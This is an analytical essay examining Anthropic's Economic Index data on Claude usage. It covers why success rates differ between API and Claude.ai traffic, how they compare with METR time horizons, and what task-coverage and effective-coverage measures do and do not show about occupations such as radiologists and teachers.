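Success is 18 points lower in the API data than on Claude.ai, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. Claude grades whole conversations on Claude.ai and single exchanges in the API data, and Appel and colleagues note that some of those exchanges come from the middle of a session. The gap therefore may not mean that businesses get worse results.

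Suppose that in the bookkeeper's three rounds, Claude's first fix fails, its second reply narrows down the problem, and its third solves it. On Claude.ai, the three rounds count as one success, but the API data would record them separately, and two of the three records would probably look like failures. The same job would then have a success rate of 100% in the Claude.ai sample and 33% in the API sample.

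A fairly small share of such fragments could explain the whole gap. If 27% of API records were intermediate steps that Claude graded as unfinished, and the rest succeeded at the Claude.ai rate of 67%, the overall API rate would be 49%. Anthropic doesn't say what share of the records came from the middle of a session, so outsiders can't tell whether 27% is too high or too low. Some fragments could also raise the rate, because a small step such as summarizing one file is easy to complete. But a request in the middle of a job may well mention the whole job, which would make a reply that does only part of it look incomplete.

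Anthropic's explanation is that conversation lets users clarify what they want and correct Claude's mistakes, and this is probably true as well. If 49% of first replies on Claude.ai were good enough, later rounds would need to fix only about a third of the rest to raise the rate to 67%. When software sorts emails unattended, nobody corrects a wrong label, so the lack of a second round is a real disadvantage. In a coding session, someone may well correct the mistake a minute later, but the correction is in a different record.

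Harder tasks don't seem to explain the API's lower success rate. Claude estimates that API tasks are shorter, and success falls with task length in both samples, so on length alone the API should do better. Claude.ai users are also more likely to bring tasks they couldn't have completed alone. Programming, where Claude succeeds less often, makes up more of the API traffic. But raising computing's share of Claude.ai conversations to the API's level would lower Claude.ai's overall success rate by only about 1.5 points, even if every computing task there had the 61% success rate of the large software cluster.

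The choice of model may have contributed. API customers pay by the amount of text processed, and they seem to match the model to the task more closely than chat users do. In February 2026, Anthropic found that for every extra $10 in the hourly wage associated with a task, the share of use for Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, rose by 2.8 percentage points in the API data and 1.5 points on Claude.ai. A company that sends its routine work to a cheaper model may accept more failures. This is only a guess without success rates for each model on each channel.

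The gap therefore doesn't show that businesses get worse results from Claude. A business could also get good results even if many individual replies fail, as long as its software detects bad replies and tries again. The columns also only roughly separate businesses from consumers, because nearly half of Claude.ai conversations are for work and about a quarter of API records aren't.

The time estimates have the same problem. If software splits a three-hour programming job into ten requests, Claude may estimate about twenty minutes of human work for each one, so the average task looks shorter even though the job is the same. The estimate of time with AI is even harder to interpret, because it counts the user's minutes, and an invoice system that runs overnight has no user present. Dividing the averages in the table gives a speedup of about 20 times for the API and 12 times for Claude.ai. Anthropic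 also found higher API speedups at every level of schooling, and suggests that single exchanges and customers' selection of tasks suited to automation could both be causes. These numbers don't show that a company saves more time by moving a given task to the API.

Part of the difference in directive use also comes from the format, because a record with one prompt and one reply has almost no room for back-and-forth. Claude still put about a third of API records in categories other than directive, so it must be relying partly on other clues, such as an error message in the prompt.

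The figures for work use and occupational groups are more reliable, because a single request from an invoice system is enough to show that the task is office work. But they measure requests, not jobs, so if coding jobs take more requests than others, computing's 52% could be well above its share of the jobs businesses give Claude.

### Whether tasks move from chat to the API

Anthropic suggested in January 2026 that tasks which prove automatable "may graduate from interactive chat to API deployment". People would first try a task in chat, where they can check each answer. Once the answers were reliable enough, a company would pay a developer to build the task into its software. For example, a bookkeeper might paste invoices into Claude.ai every Friday for a few months, until her firm's accounting system starts sending them to Claude automatically.

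Moving a task from chat to the API would be a sign of automation because the company no longer needs a person to start each request and read each reply. Building the software also costs money, so a company that pays for it presumably expects to use it many times. Anthropic argues that when a job's tasks move to the API, the job may be closer to changing. Its example is customer service representatives, since automated support for payment and billing problems is common in the API data. Separating chat use from API use also matters for employment research, where the two have given opposite results.

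By February 2026, programming seemed to be moving from chat to more automated workflows, as Anthropic describes it. Since August 2025, the share of computer and mathematical tasks had risen by 14% in the API data and fallen by 18% on Claude.ai. Claude Code had grown to a large share of the API sample.

Some coding probably moved from Claude.ai to the API, but these figures don't measure how much. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small API calls. If a programmer moves one debugging conversation to Claude Code and the tool makes thirty calls, Claude.ai loses one conversation and the API gains thirty records. Coding's share of Claude.ai also falls as casual users join, even if no programmer leaves.

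Moving to Claude Code also differs from what happened to the bookkeeper's invoices, because a programmer who switches from a chat window to a coding tool is often still giving instructions and looking at the results. The programmer may be delegating more than before, but the company hasn't necessarily removed a person from the process. In a separate study, Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

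Anthropic found that automation's share of API records fell sharply between November and February, which fits this less dramatic account. If the arriving work were mostly unattended, that share should have held steady or grown. Interactive coding sessions could have caused the fall, though Anthropic doesn't test this. The March report also describes the rise in augmentation on the API as slight, which would mean that more records fitted neither group. One might expect this if the sample now contained more fragments of longer jobs.

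Sales and trading give better evidence of automation. Two groups of API workflows at least doubled their shares between November and February. In sales outreach, Claude researches potential business customers, adds to the records of existing ones and drafts cold emails. In market monitoring, it watches prices or positions, proposes investments and keeps traders informed. Companies can run both continuously, with a person checking only the final email or recommendation, if at all.

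Growth in API use for sales research doesn't show that the work migrated from chat. To show that, Anthropic would need to find that the same companies had used Claude.ai for sales research and then stopped, or at least that sales research had declined on Claude.ai as it grew in the API. Anthropic reports neither finding. Some companies may have built API systems for sales research without ever trying the task in chat. Because the sample counts requests, a few customers with very large systems could also strongly affect the shares.

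Over the same period, management tasks rose from 3% to 5% of Claude.ai conversations, partly because people used Claude to prepare investment memos and answer customers' questions. Under the migration hypothesis, answering customers is the kind of work that would be done through the API. The users who do it in chat could be small businesses for which building software isn't worthwhile, or early users who will automate the work later.

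### Delegation in Claude Code

The June 2026 report compares Claude Code sessions with conversations in chat and Cowork. Because it counts Claude Code use by session, a job that needed dozens of API calls counts once instead of appearing as separate fragments.

Claude had 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code on the five-point scale. That difference is sizable, given that software and personal requests had the same average autonomy in November.

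About two-thirds of the difference in autonomy came from people delegating more of the same kinds of task, and the rest came from what they used each product to make. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. For scripts and code snippets, the gap in autonomy was 0.53 points. Claude Code had the higher score for 26 of the 31 kinds of output Anthropic compared.

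More capable models explain at most part of this gap. Opus handled 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But among conversations with Sonnet, a less powerful model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

The difference may also come from the users. Someone who knows exactly what an article should contain may give Claude Code one long instruction, while someone still working out what to say may prefer to talk it through in chat. The comparison doesn't follow the same people across both products. It fits the idea that people delegate more when work moves out of chat, but it can't show how much work has moved.

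The difference in units could account for much of the apparent conflict between this result and the January data, in which API records showed less autonomy than Claude.ai conversations. Over a whole Claude Code session, Claude may choose a design, write the program and decide how to test it, while a single API request might contain only one of those steps. The November API data also included email sorting and other narrow business tasks that aren't part of the Claude Code comparison.

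The June figures aren't directly comparable with the November series. Anthropic switched to continuous sampling, combined Cowork with chat, and showed Claude Code separately from the API in its charts. In February, the API sample had included Claude Code traffic. If the API's share of programming or automation differs between the two reports, that may be because Anthropic counted different traffic, even if businesses used Claude the same way.

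## How often Claude succeeds, and how success falls as tasks get harder

In the January report, Anthropic writes that Claude "struggles on more complex tasks", but how much its success rate falls depends on the measure of complexity. When Anthropic ranks Claude.ai tasks by the schooling a reader needs to understand the prompts, the success rate drops only from 70% to 66%. When it ranks API tasks by the time a person would need to do them, the rate drops from about 60% to about 45%. Claude judged its own success in both cases.

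### Success and speedup by schooling

For these comparisons, Anthropic averaged the conversations under each O*NET task and kept only tasks with at least 100 conversations. On Claude.ai, the average speedup was 9x for prompts that take 12 years of schooling to understand (a US high school education) and 12x for those that take 16 years (a college degree).

Claude succeeded less often on harder tasks. It completed 70% of tasks below high school level, such as answering basic questions about products, and 66% of college-level tasks, such as developing analysis plans.

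Anthropic tested whether the extra failures on complex tasks cancel out their larger speedups, once by leaving out tasks with low success rates and once by discounting each speedup by the chance of success. Complex tasks still had larger speedups in both tests.

A rough way to discount the speedup for failures is to multiply its natural logarithm by the success rate. Anthropic also uses the logarithm when it adds up gains across the economy. College-level prompts score 0.66 × ln 12 = 1.64, and high school prompts score 0.70 × ln 9 = 1.54, so the discount cuts the college prompts' lead from 13% to 7%. The true gap is probably a little wider, because the 70% success rate is for prompts below high school level and is therefore an upper value for high school prompts.

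Counting hours instead of logarithms changes the ranking. Suppose people bring Claude 100 one-hour tasks at each level and do the failed ones by hand. At high school level, 70 successes take 6.7 minutes each and 30 failures take an hour each, for a total of 37.8 hours. At college level, 66 successes take 5 minutes each and 34 failures take an hour each, for a total of 39.5 hours. The college-level total is higher because a speedup of 12 instead of 9 saves less than two extra minutes per success, while each additional failure adds almost an hour.

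If the true success rate for high school prompts were 68% instead of 70%, the two totals would be equal. Claude therefore seems to save about the same amount of time on complex and simple tasks of the same length. College-level tasks may well be longer, in which case each success would save more time.

The schooling needed to understand a prompt also explains little of the 17-point gap in success between software requests and personal ones. Software prompts require 4.7 more years of schooling than personal ones, which would account for at most about five points of the gap.

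### Success by task length

On the API, Claude completed around 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and roughly 45% of those that would take five hours or more. The straight line Anthropic fitted to the data crosses 50% success at 3.5 hours.

On Claude.ai, success falls much more slowly as tasks get longer, and the fitted line would reach 50% only at about 19 hours. This estimate is an extrapolation, and small changes in the line's slope would move it a lot. If the line passes near the overall averages of 67% success and 3.1 hours, success falls by about one percentage point per hour. If it fell by 1.5 points per hour, the line would reach 50% at about 14 hours, and if it fell by 0.5 points, at about 37 hours.

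The 3.5-hour figure needs less extrapolation, but it doesn't describe a typical API request. The average API record has a human-only time of 1.7 hours and a success rate of 49%, while the fitted line gives about 56% at that length. This is probably because the chart counts each O*NET task once, no matter how many records it has. Computing tasks make up about half of the records but far fewer than half of the tasks. If Claude does worse than average on them, as it seems to on Claude.ai, the success rate will be lower for the average record than for the average task.

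Both figures also depend on how strictly Claude grades. The illustrative grader from earlier marks 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes. With that grader, a reported rate of 60% means a true rate of 50%. The reported API rate is 60% for tasks of under an hour, so Claude's true 50% point would be under an hour, not 3.5 hours.

### METR's time horizon

Anthropic compares these figures with 50% time horizons from METR, the testing group whose estimates for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 appeared earlier. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

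METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task, with tools for carrying out the work, and scores most results automatically. Finally, it fits a curve that has roughly this form:

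p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. When models complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had varied results on the rest.

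METR's estimate of about 2 hours for Sonnet 4.5 is the one to compare with Anthropic's figures. METR's exact estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR researcher David Rein.

| Data | Who chooses the tasks | Source of human time | Judge of success | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Sonnet 4.5 | METR | Mostly timed professionals | Mostly automatic scoring | About 2 hours |
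| API | Customers | Claude's estimate | Claude | 3.5 hours |
| Claude.ai | Users | Claude's estimate | Claude | About 19 hours, by extrapolation |

The gap between 2 and 3.5 hours may not mean much. METR treats its human times as exact, but people differ widely in how long they take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 2-hour horizon could then be anywhere from under 1 hour to about 4.5 hours, which is still far below the 19 hours on Claude.ai.

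### How METR's figures have changed since

METR's time horizon estimates have risen quickly since November 2025. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but noted that this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In January, she had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she already thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

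The uncertainty comes from a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took eight hours or more. METR measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

Multiplying a model's time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rise from about 2 hours for Sonnet 4.5 to about 12 hours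 for Opus 4.6 is above that range, so it probably reflects a real and large improvement.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of evaluations that METR published on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. For one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

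### Why success lasts longer in Claude's usage data

Anthropic's main explanation is that METR assigns its tasks, while users choose what to bring to Claude. Suppose a company has 100 long tasks and Claude could complete 30 of them. If employees can roughly tell which ones are suitable, they might bring Claude 40 tasks, including 28 that it can do. The measured success rate would then be 70%, although Claude can do only 30% of the company's long tasks.

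Users also consider how long it takes to explain a task and how much time they'd save. Somebody may not bother to describe a long, messy job even if Claude has a fair chance of succeeding at it. API customers have another reason to be selective, because they have to build software around each use.

In a conversation, a user can also raise the success rate by splitting a job into steps and correcting mistakes. Suppose a job has four steps and Claude gets each one right 80% of the time. Without correction, it completes the whole job 41% of the time. If a user checks every step and asks for one retry after a mistake, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole job succeeds 85% of the time.

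This helps explain why success falls so slowly on Claude.ai, but it can't explain why the API figure is higher than METR's. An API record contains only one reply, while METR's test lets a model work through many steps and fix its own errors, so the API figure should be lower. It may be higher because users choose tasks that suit Claude, because the grading is generous, or because Claude's time estimates are wrong, and more than one of these may apply.

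A task in Claude's data can also be long only because it repeats a short task many times. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because they can easily be split up. Claude's estimate of human-only time has no such rule. Writing forty short product descriptions might take a person a full day, but the last is no harder than the first. If many of the long tasks on Claude.ai are like this, success would fall slowly with length even if Claude were poor at long, connected projects.

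Averaging also hides some of the decline. Suppose 80 debugging chats would each take a person half an hour and succeed 75% of the time, and 20 would take 15 hours and succeed 25% of the time. Anthropic's chart would show all 100 as a single O*NET task averaging 3.4 hours with a 65% success rate, so the drop between short and long debugging jobs would disappear. The chart therefore compares types of task and can't show how success changes as one type of task gets longer.

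Many of Claude's failures seem to have little to do with task length. Success on METR's curve approaches 100% as tasks get very short, but on the API it's only about 60% for tasks under an hour. Some of these short requests may be unclear or lack information that Claude needs, and others may be fragments of longer jobs that look incomplete. Two models could therefore have the same 50% horizon even if one is far more reliable on short tasks.

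The choice of a 50% threshold matters for the same reason. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used an 80% threshold to compare benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on AI use inside their own companies. For the same models, the horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from a broader index of AI capability, not from METR measurements, so the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain.

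This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that horizons are longer in real use than on METR's benchmark. However, at an 80% success threshold, the November 2025 data wouldn't give Claude a useful horizon, because success on the API was about 60% even for the shortest tasks, and the fitted line for Claude.ai probably starts at around 70%. Real-world horizons can therefore look longer or shorter than METR's, depending on the threshold and on who chooses the tasks.

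Results can also look much worse when an employer assigns the work and sets the standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six current models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two had the highest scores on Epoch's capability index.

### Why a better model may not raise the success rate

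Anthropic warns that a more capable model might not show any improvement in this kind of chart, because users may respond by bringing harder versions of the same tasks. The following invented figures show how this could happen:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy requests | 75% | 85% |
| Success on hard requests | 35% | 49% |
| Share of requests that are hard | 20% | 50% |
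| Overall success | 67% | 67% |

The newer model is better at both easy and hard requests, but the overall success rate stays the same because users now bring it more hard ones. Comparing success within each O*NET task wouldn't solve the problem, since an easy bug and a hard one can have the same label.

The success rate could also rise without any improvement in the model. Personal requests succeeded more often than average in November 2025, and by February 2026 they made up a larger share of Claude.ai conversations. If the additional personal requests succeeded about as often as the earlier ones, they would have raised the average slightly.

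In its summary of the January findings, Anthropic (2026) promised to track task horizons in later reports. The main text of the March report does not update the 3.5-hour or 19-hour figures. A change in either figure would have been hard to interpret anyway without knowing how users' requests had changed. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, though it has to keep adding harder ones.

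### Experienced users succeed more often

In its March report, Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users, and found that the experienced group's conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The report's introduction gives the difference as 10%. A relative increase of 10% would equal 5 points only if newer users succeeded about half the time, so the percentage-point figure is safer to use.

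Part of the gap exists because the groups ask for different things. When Anthropic compared the groups within the same O*NET task and request cluster, such as requests for a financial analysis or valuation of a particular company, the gap shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points after Anthropic also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country.

Experienced users succeeded more often, by a margin as large as the difference in success between tasks below high school level and college-level tasks. They did so despite writing more complex prompts. The schooling needed to read a prompt rose by almost one year for each additional year the person had used Claude.

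Anthropic suggests that people may get better at using Claude through practice. This is plausible because experienced users hand over whole tasks less often and go back and forth with Claude more, which gives them more chances to correct mistakes. They may also have learned which requests are likely to work. The 3-point figure would leave out any benefit from choosing better tasks, because it compares people within the same task.

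But the same gap could appear even if nobody learned anything. Suppose half of all new users succeed 80% of the time and the other half 55%, perhaps because Claude suits their needs less well. The average is 67.5%. If a fifth of the first group and three-fifths of the second give up within six months, those who remain will average about 72%, which is 4 points higher only because of who stayed.

Early users may also have been more technical from the start. Anthropic's controls rule out the explanation that experienced users just bring different kinds of tasks, but they can't remove differences in skill between two people who ask for the same kind of financial analysis. On the other hand, experienced users may bring harder versions of the same task, which would hide some of their advantage.

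Anthropic acknowledges both problems and expects to separate these explanations better over time. It could do so by following accounts from sign-up and comparing the early conversations of people who stayed with those of people who left. If the two groups had similar success in their first weeks, and the people who stayed went on to do better than new users of the same models, learning would be the more likely explanation.

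## How many occupations have a quarter of their tasks done with Claude

In the first report of the series, Handa and colleagues found that 36% of occupations had at least a quarter of their O*NET tasks in the Claude.ai data. In January 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 49%. This is a share of occupations, and it doesn't measure how many people in them use Claude or for how many hours, so it doesn't show that half of all workers use Claude for a quarter of their work.

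Physical therapists just reached the threshold in the first report, with a quarter of their tasks in the data. These included research and patient education but not hands-on treatment. Only 11% of occupations, including marketing managers, had at least half of their tasks in the data, and about 4% had at least three quarters. That last group included foreign language and literature teachers. People used Claude for teaching tasks such as planning course content, but not for writing grant proposals or keeping student records.

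### What puts an occupation over the line

Both figures use task coverage, the share of an occupation's tasks that appear in the data at all. A task needs at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts to appear, so an occupation with 20 tasks could reach a quarter with only 75 conversations in a million. The same five people could have written all 75, and they needn't work in that occupation. The most common task has about 60,000 conversations but adds no more to an occupation's coverage than a task with 15.

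The number of workers in an occupation doesn't affect the figure either. Imagine an economy with only a million cashiers and 10,000 technical writers. If a quarter of the technical writers' tasks appeared in the data and none of the cashiers' did, 50% of occupations would meet the threshold, but they would employ only 1% of workers. Anthropic makes the misreading more likely by writing "jobs" in its summary of the report when it means occupations. People in the same occupation also do different mixes of its tasks. Anthropic later gave this as one reason surveyed users thought AI could do more of their work than the usage data suggested.

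The 49% also pools all the reports up to January. Once a task has appeared in one report, it continues to count even if it never appears again, so the figure can't fall. Some of the increase from 36% may therefore come from adding more samples. For example, a task with a steady rate of 12 conversations per million would, by chance, reach 15 or more in about 23% of samples of a million. After four such samples, the probability that it had counted at least once would be about 64%, even though its rate of use hadn't changed.

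This assumes that Anthropic merges the task lists from each report, which seems likely from its description. A figure for November 2025 alone would be a fairer comparison with the 36%. Part of the increase is probably real, since Claude's abilities and the range of its users both grew during the year, but the pooled figure can't show how much.

In its March 2026 report, Anthropic found that the share of occupations with a quarter of their tasks done with Claude had barely changed from 49%. The February sample contained far fewer new tasks than the November one. People were spreading their use over a wider range of tasks, but almost all of these had appeared in earlier samples. Because the figure pools the samples, it would not have fallen even if people had stopped using Claude for some tasks. Anthropic did not update the figure in its June report.

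### From tasks to working time

Task coverage treats a task that fills most of the day the same as one that comes up twice a year, and it ignores whether Claude did the task well. In January, Anthropic introduced effective AI coverage to correct for both. It estimates the share of a worker's day that Claude could perform successfully, in four steps:

1. Estimate how long each task takes. These estimates come from Tamkin and McCrory's earlier study of productivity.
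2. Adjust for how often workers do the task, using O*NET's surveys of workers, to get its share of their time.
3. Multiply that share by Claude's success rate on the task in the Claude.ai data. A task that doesn't appear in the data gets zero.
4. Add up the results for all the occupation's tasks.

An invented job with nine tasks and a 40-hour week shows how this works. Claude users have brought it two of the nine.

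| Task | Hours each time | Times a week | Share of time | Success rate | Effective coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | 1 | 24 | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Second task | 2 | 2 | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Seven other tasks | varies | varies | 30% | not in the data | 0% |
| Whole job | | | 100% | | 48% |

Task coverage is two out of nine, or 22%, but effective coverage is 48%. If each of the two covered tasks took only 5% of the worker's time, with the same success rates, task coverage would still be 22% but effective coverage would be 6.5%.

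This is a better measure of how much of a job Claude might do, but it has some of the same weaknesses. The number of conversations still doesn't matter beyond the threshold, so the main task would add its full 42 points whether 15 people or 15,000 brought it to Claude. The measure describes what could happen if Claude did all of this work as well as it did in the sampled chats, which came from people who chose to ask Claude.

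Rare tasks also have unreliable success rates. With 15 conversations, a success rate of 67% has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points from sampling alone. When Anthropic compared success rates by schooling, it used a minimum of 100 conversations, which would reduce the margin to about 9 points. For effective coverage, however, it kept every task above the threshold of 15.

### Occupations that rise and fall

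Data entry keyers have one of the highest effective coverages of any occupation. Only two of their nine tasks appear in the usage data, but one of them, reading source documents and entering the data, takes up most of their time, and Claude usually succeeds at it. Medical transcriptionists and radiologists also rank higher by effective coverage than by the share of their tasks that appear in the data, because people use Claude for the tasks that take up most of these workers' time.

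Microbiologists, teachers and software developers all rank as less affected than they would by task coverage alone. Half of microbiologists' tasks appear in the data, but the most time-consuming one, hands-on research with laboratory equipment, does not.

An occupation's coverage can fall on the effective measure even when Claude can do much of the job. Anthropic finds that occupations with very high task coverage usually have effective coverage below their task coverage, mostly because of arithmetic. Claude's average success rate on Claude.ai is 67%, so an occupation with 90% task coverage would have effective coverage of about 60% if its covered tasks took an ordinary share of the time. For the two measures to be equal, an occupation's covered tasks have to take up about one and a half times their ordinary share of the time.

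Software developers could therefore fall a long way and still have a high score. If people used Claude for every software developer task, and Claude succeeded at the 61% rate of the large software cluster, effective coverage would be 61% rather than 100%. That is still well above the 48% in the invented job, which counts as a big riser.

### Whether Claude does a radiologist's work

Anthropic reports high success rates for two of radiologists' tasks, interpreting diagnostic images and preparing reports on them, and describes these as core knowledge work that "dominates their workday". Radiologists are a surprising case because so much depends on what that first task means in a chat.

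Some of these conversations are probably very different from a radiologist reading a scan. A patient might paste in a finished report and ask what a "small effusion" is, and Claude could match the chat to the task of interpreting images. Explaining a finished report is also much easier than writing one from the scan, which could partly account for the high success rates.

Others may be closer to the real work. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) describe patients who upload scans to chatbots, sometimes instead of consulting a doctor. Their survey of ten radiologists and trainees found widespread use of consumer chatbots for difficult scans. Anthropic doesn't say how its conversations divide between patients, trainees and radiologists.

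Datta and colleagues also tested how well chatbots read images. In August 2025, they gave five AI models 50 difficult cases and asked for a single diagnosis for each. Radiologists scored 83% and trainees 45%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%. The models would have done better on easier scans, and most of the January data came from a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, a score of 1% makes it doubtful that Claude could reliably do a radiologist's main task or judge whether its own diagnosis was correct.

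AI models have since improved a lot at this. CRASH Lab, which built the test, reports in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's model scored 51%. The lab then released a harder version with 200 cases that also takes into account how confident a model is in its answer. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, human experts scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models scored 758. Many models still gave wrong findings with full confidence.

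Anthropic may also have overestimated how much of the day radiologists spend on images. According to *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in Works in Progress, diagnosis takes up a minority of their time, and they spend the rest on other activities, such as talking to patients and other doctors. Slashdot's summary of the article, *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, says they spend 36% of their time interpreting images, which could still be their largest single task. Even if Claude read every image correctly, that task would add only 36 points to effective coverage, and at Claude's average success rate it would add 24. Writing reports could add more if the 36% doesn't already include it.

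Radiologists do use AI for some of this work, but mostly specialized tools rather than general chatbots. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) counts 253 new US approvals of AI radiology products in a year, compared with 25 on the market in 2016. These systems can find abnormalities, measure tumors and move urgent scans up the queue. According to Wu's *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026), some can also write preliminary interpretations. Anthropic could therefore be right that AI will affect radiologists more than task coverage suggests, even if the Claude.ai conversations are weak evidence for it.

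So far, the tools don't seem to have reduced the need for radiologists. US training programs in diagnostic radiology offered 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, according to Slashdot. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can even slow radiologists down, because somebody has to work out which findings are real. Some tools will probably also increase the number of images radiologists have to read, according to Issue Number One.

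Effective coverage leaves out the time this checking takes. In the invented job, assume that checking Claude's work takes a quarter of the time the task would take, and that the worker redoes every failure from scratch. The time saved then falls from 70% to 45% on the main task, from 60% to 35% on the second task, and from 48% to about 31% over the whole job. In radiology, where a missed tumor can be fatal, checking could take much more than a quarter of the task's time.

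### A lecture in a chat window

Anthropic gives a similar warning about teachers. If Claude takes over data entry, a clerk probably has less data to enter. But when a conversation matches the task of giving a lecture, it's "less clear how this translates to reduced lecture time". A student who asks Claude to explain photosynthesis may get something like a lecture, but the teacher still has to lecture the class.

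The time weights make this problem worse. If lecturing takes up 30% of a teacher's time and Claude succeeds in 70% of the matching conversations, the task adds 21 points to the teacher's effective coverage. All 21 points could come from students studying outside class, which wouldn't shorten anyone's working day. Teachers' effective coverage is lower than their task coverage, but it may still overestimate how much of their work Claude could do for them.

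Anthropic suggested using API data to find out which tasks companies have built into their regular work. It later published a measure called observed exposure that gives more weight to automated work use. But it calculated January's effective coverage using only Claude.ai data, in which fewer than half of the conversations are for work.

### The Open Source Economic Index

Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, built an index like Anthropic's from public data. They found that only 0.4% of occupations had AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks, compared with 4% in Anthropic's first report. The 36% and 49% figures are not comparable because they use a threshold of a quarter of tasks.

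| | Handa and colleagues | Somerstep and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One million Claude.ai conversations | 789,768 work-related English chats with ChatGPT, from the WildChat collection |
| Models | Claude models of late 2024 and early 2025 | ChatGPT models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini |
| Tasks per chat | One | Up to three |
| Matching | Claude chooses its way down a tree of tasks | Software finds the three tasks closest in meaning, and a model removes poor matches |
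| Threshold | 15 conversations and 5 accounts | Adjusted for the smaller sample |
| Occupations with three quarters of tasks | About 4% | 0.4% |

The open index's smaller sample probably doesn't explain the gap. Somerstep and colleagues matched 668,380 chats to at least one task, and most of those to three, for a total of about 1.67 million matches. Handa and colleagues had at most a million. With more matches and an adjusted threshold, one might expect the open index to find more tasks in use, not fewer.

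The matches must therefore be more concentrated on certain tasks. The users could explain this. WildChat's chats came from people who were offered free access to ChatGPT, and they may have asked about a narrower range of work than Claude's customers did. Many also used older models that could do less. Arts and media had the largest share of use in the open index, while computing had the largest share in Anthropic's.

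The matching method could also be responsible. A search for the three closest tasks may keep returning the same broadly worded ones, such as writing or editing text, and rarely reach an occupation's more specialized tasks. Claude's choices in the tree may also spread similar chats over many near-duplicate tasks, which would raise Anthropic's coverage. To separate the two explanations, someone would need to run both methods on the same chats. Anthropic could do this because WildChat is public.

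A tenfold gap at this threshold can also come from a smaller difference in use. Suppose occupations have 20 tasks each, and every task has the same independent chance of appearing in the data. If that chance is 60%, about 13% of occupations will have at least 15 tasks appear. If it is 50%, only about 2% will. Nearly all would pass the quarter mark in both cases. The share of occupations above three quarters is therefore very sensitive to modest differences in data and method, so neither 4% nor 0.4% is a firm estimate of how deeply people use AI across the economy.

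Somerstep and colleagues also point out that a task's presence in chats doesn't show that AI can do it reliably. They tested an AI agent, Kimi-k2.5, on almost 5,000 invented workplace requests from nine occupations, rather than grading the chats. For example, an HR specialist might ask the agent to find an employee's record, check her remaining leave and schedule a skills test. The agent had to use several software tools in the right order, and an AI judge compared its actions with an answer key.

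The agent averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the right steps, but it got only about 60% of the tool calls right. For example, it might follow the right steps to schedule the HR specialist's test but enter the wrong employee. The share of requests the agent could complete was larger than the share whose tasks appeared regularly in WildChat, so Somerstep and colleagues conclude that AI's abilities are ahead of its use.

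Unlike effective coverage, this test doesn't depend on which tasks users choose. But Kimi-k2.5 also wrote the requests and simulated the software tools, so the results may not apply to a real office, where records are incomplete and a wrong entry can go unnoticed for weeks.

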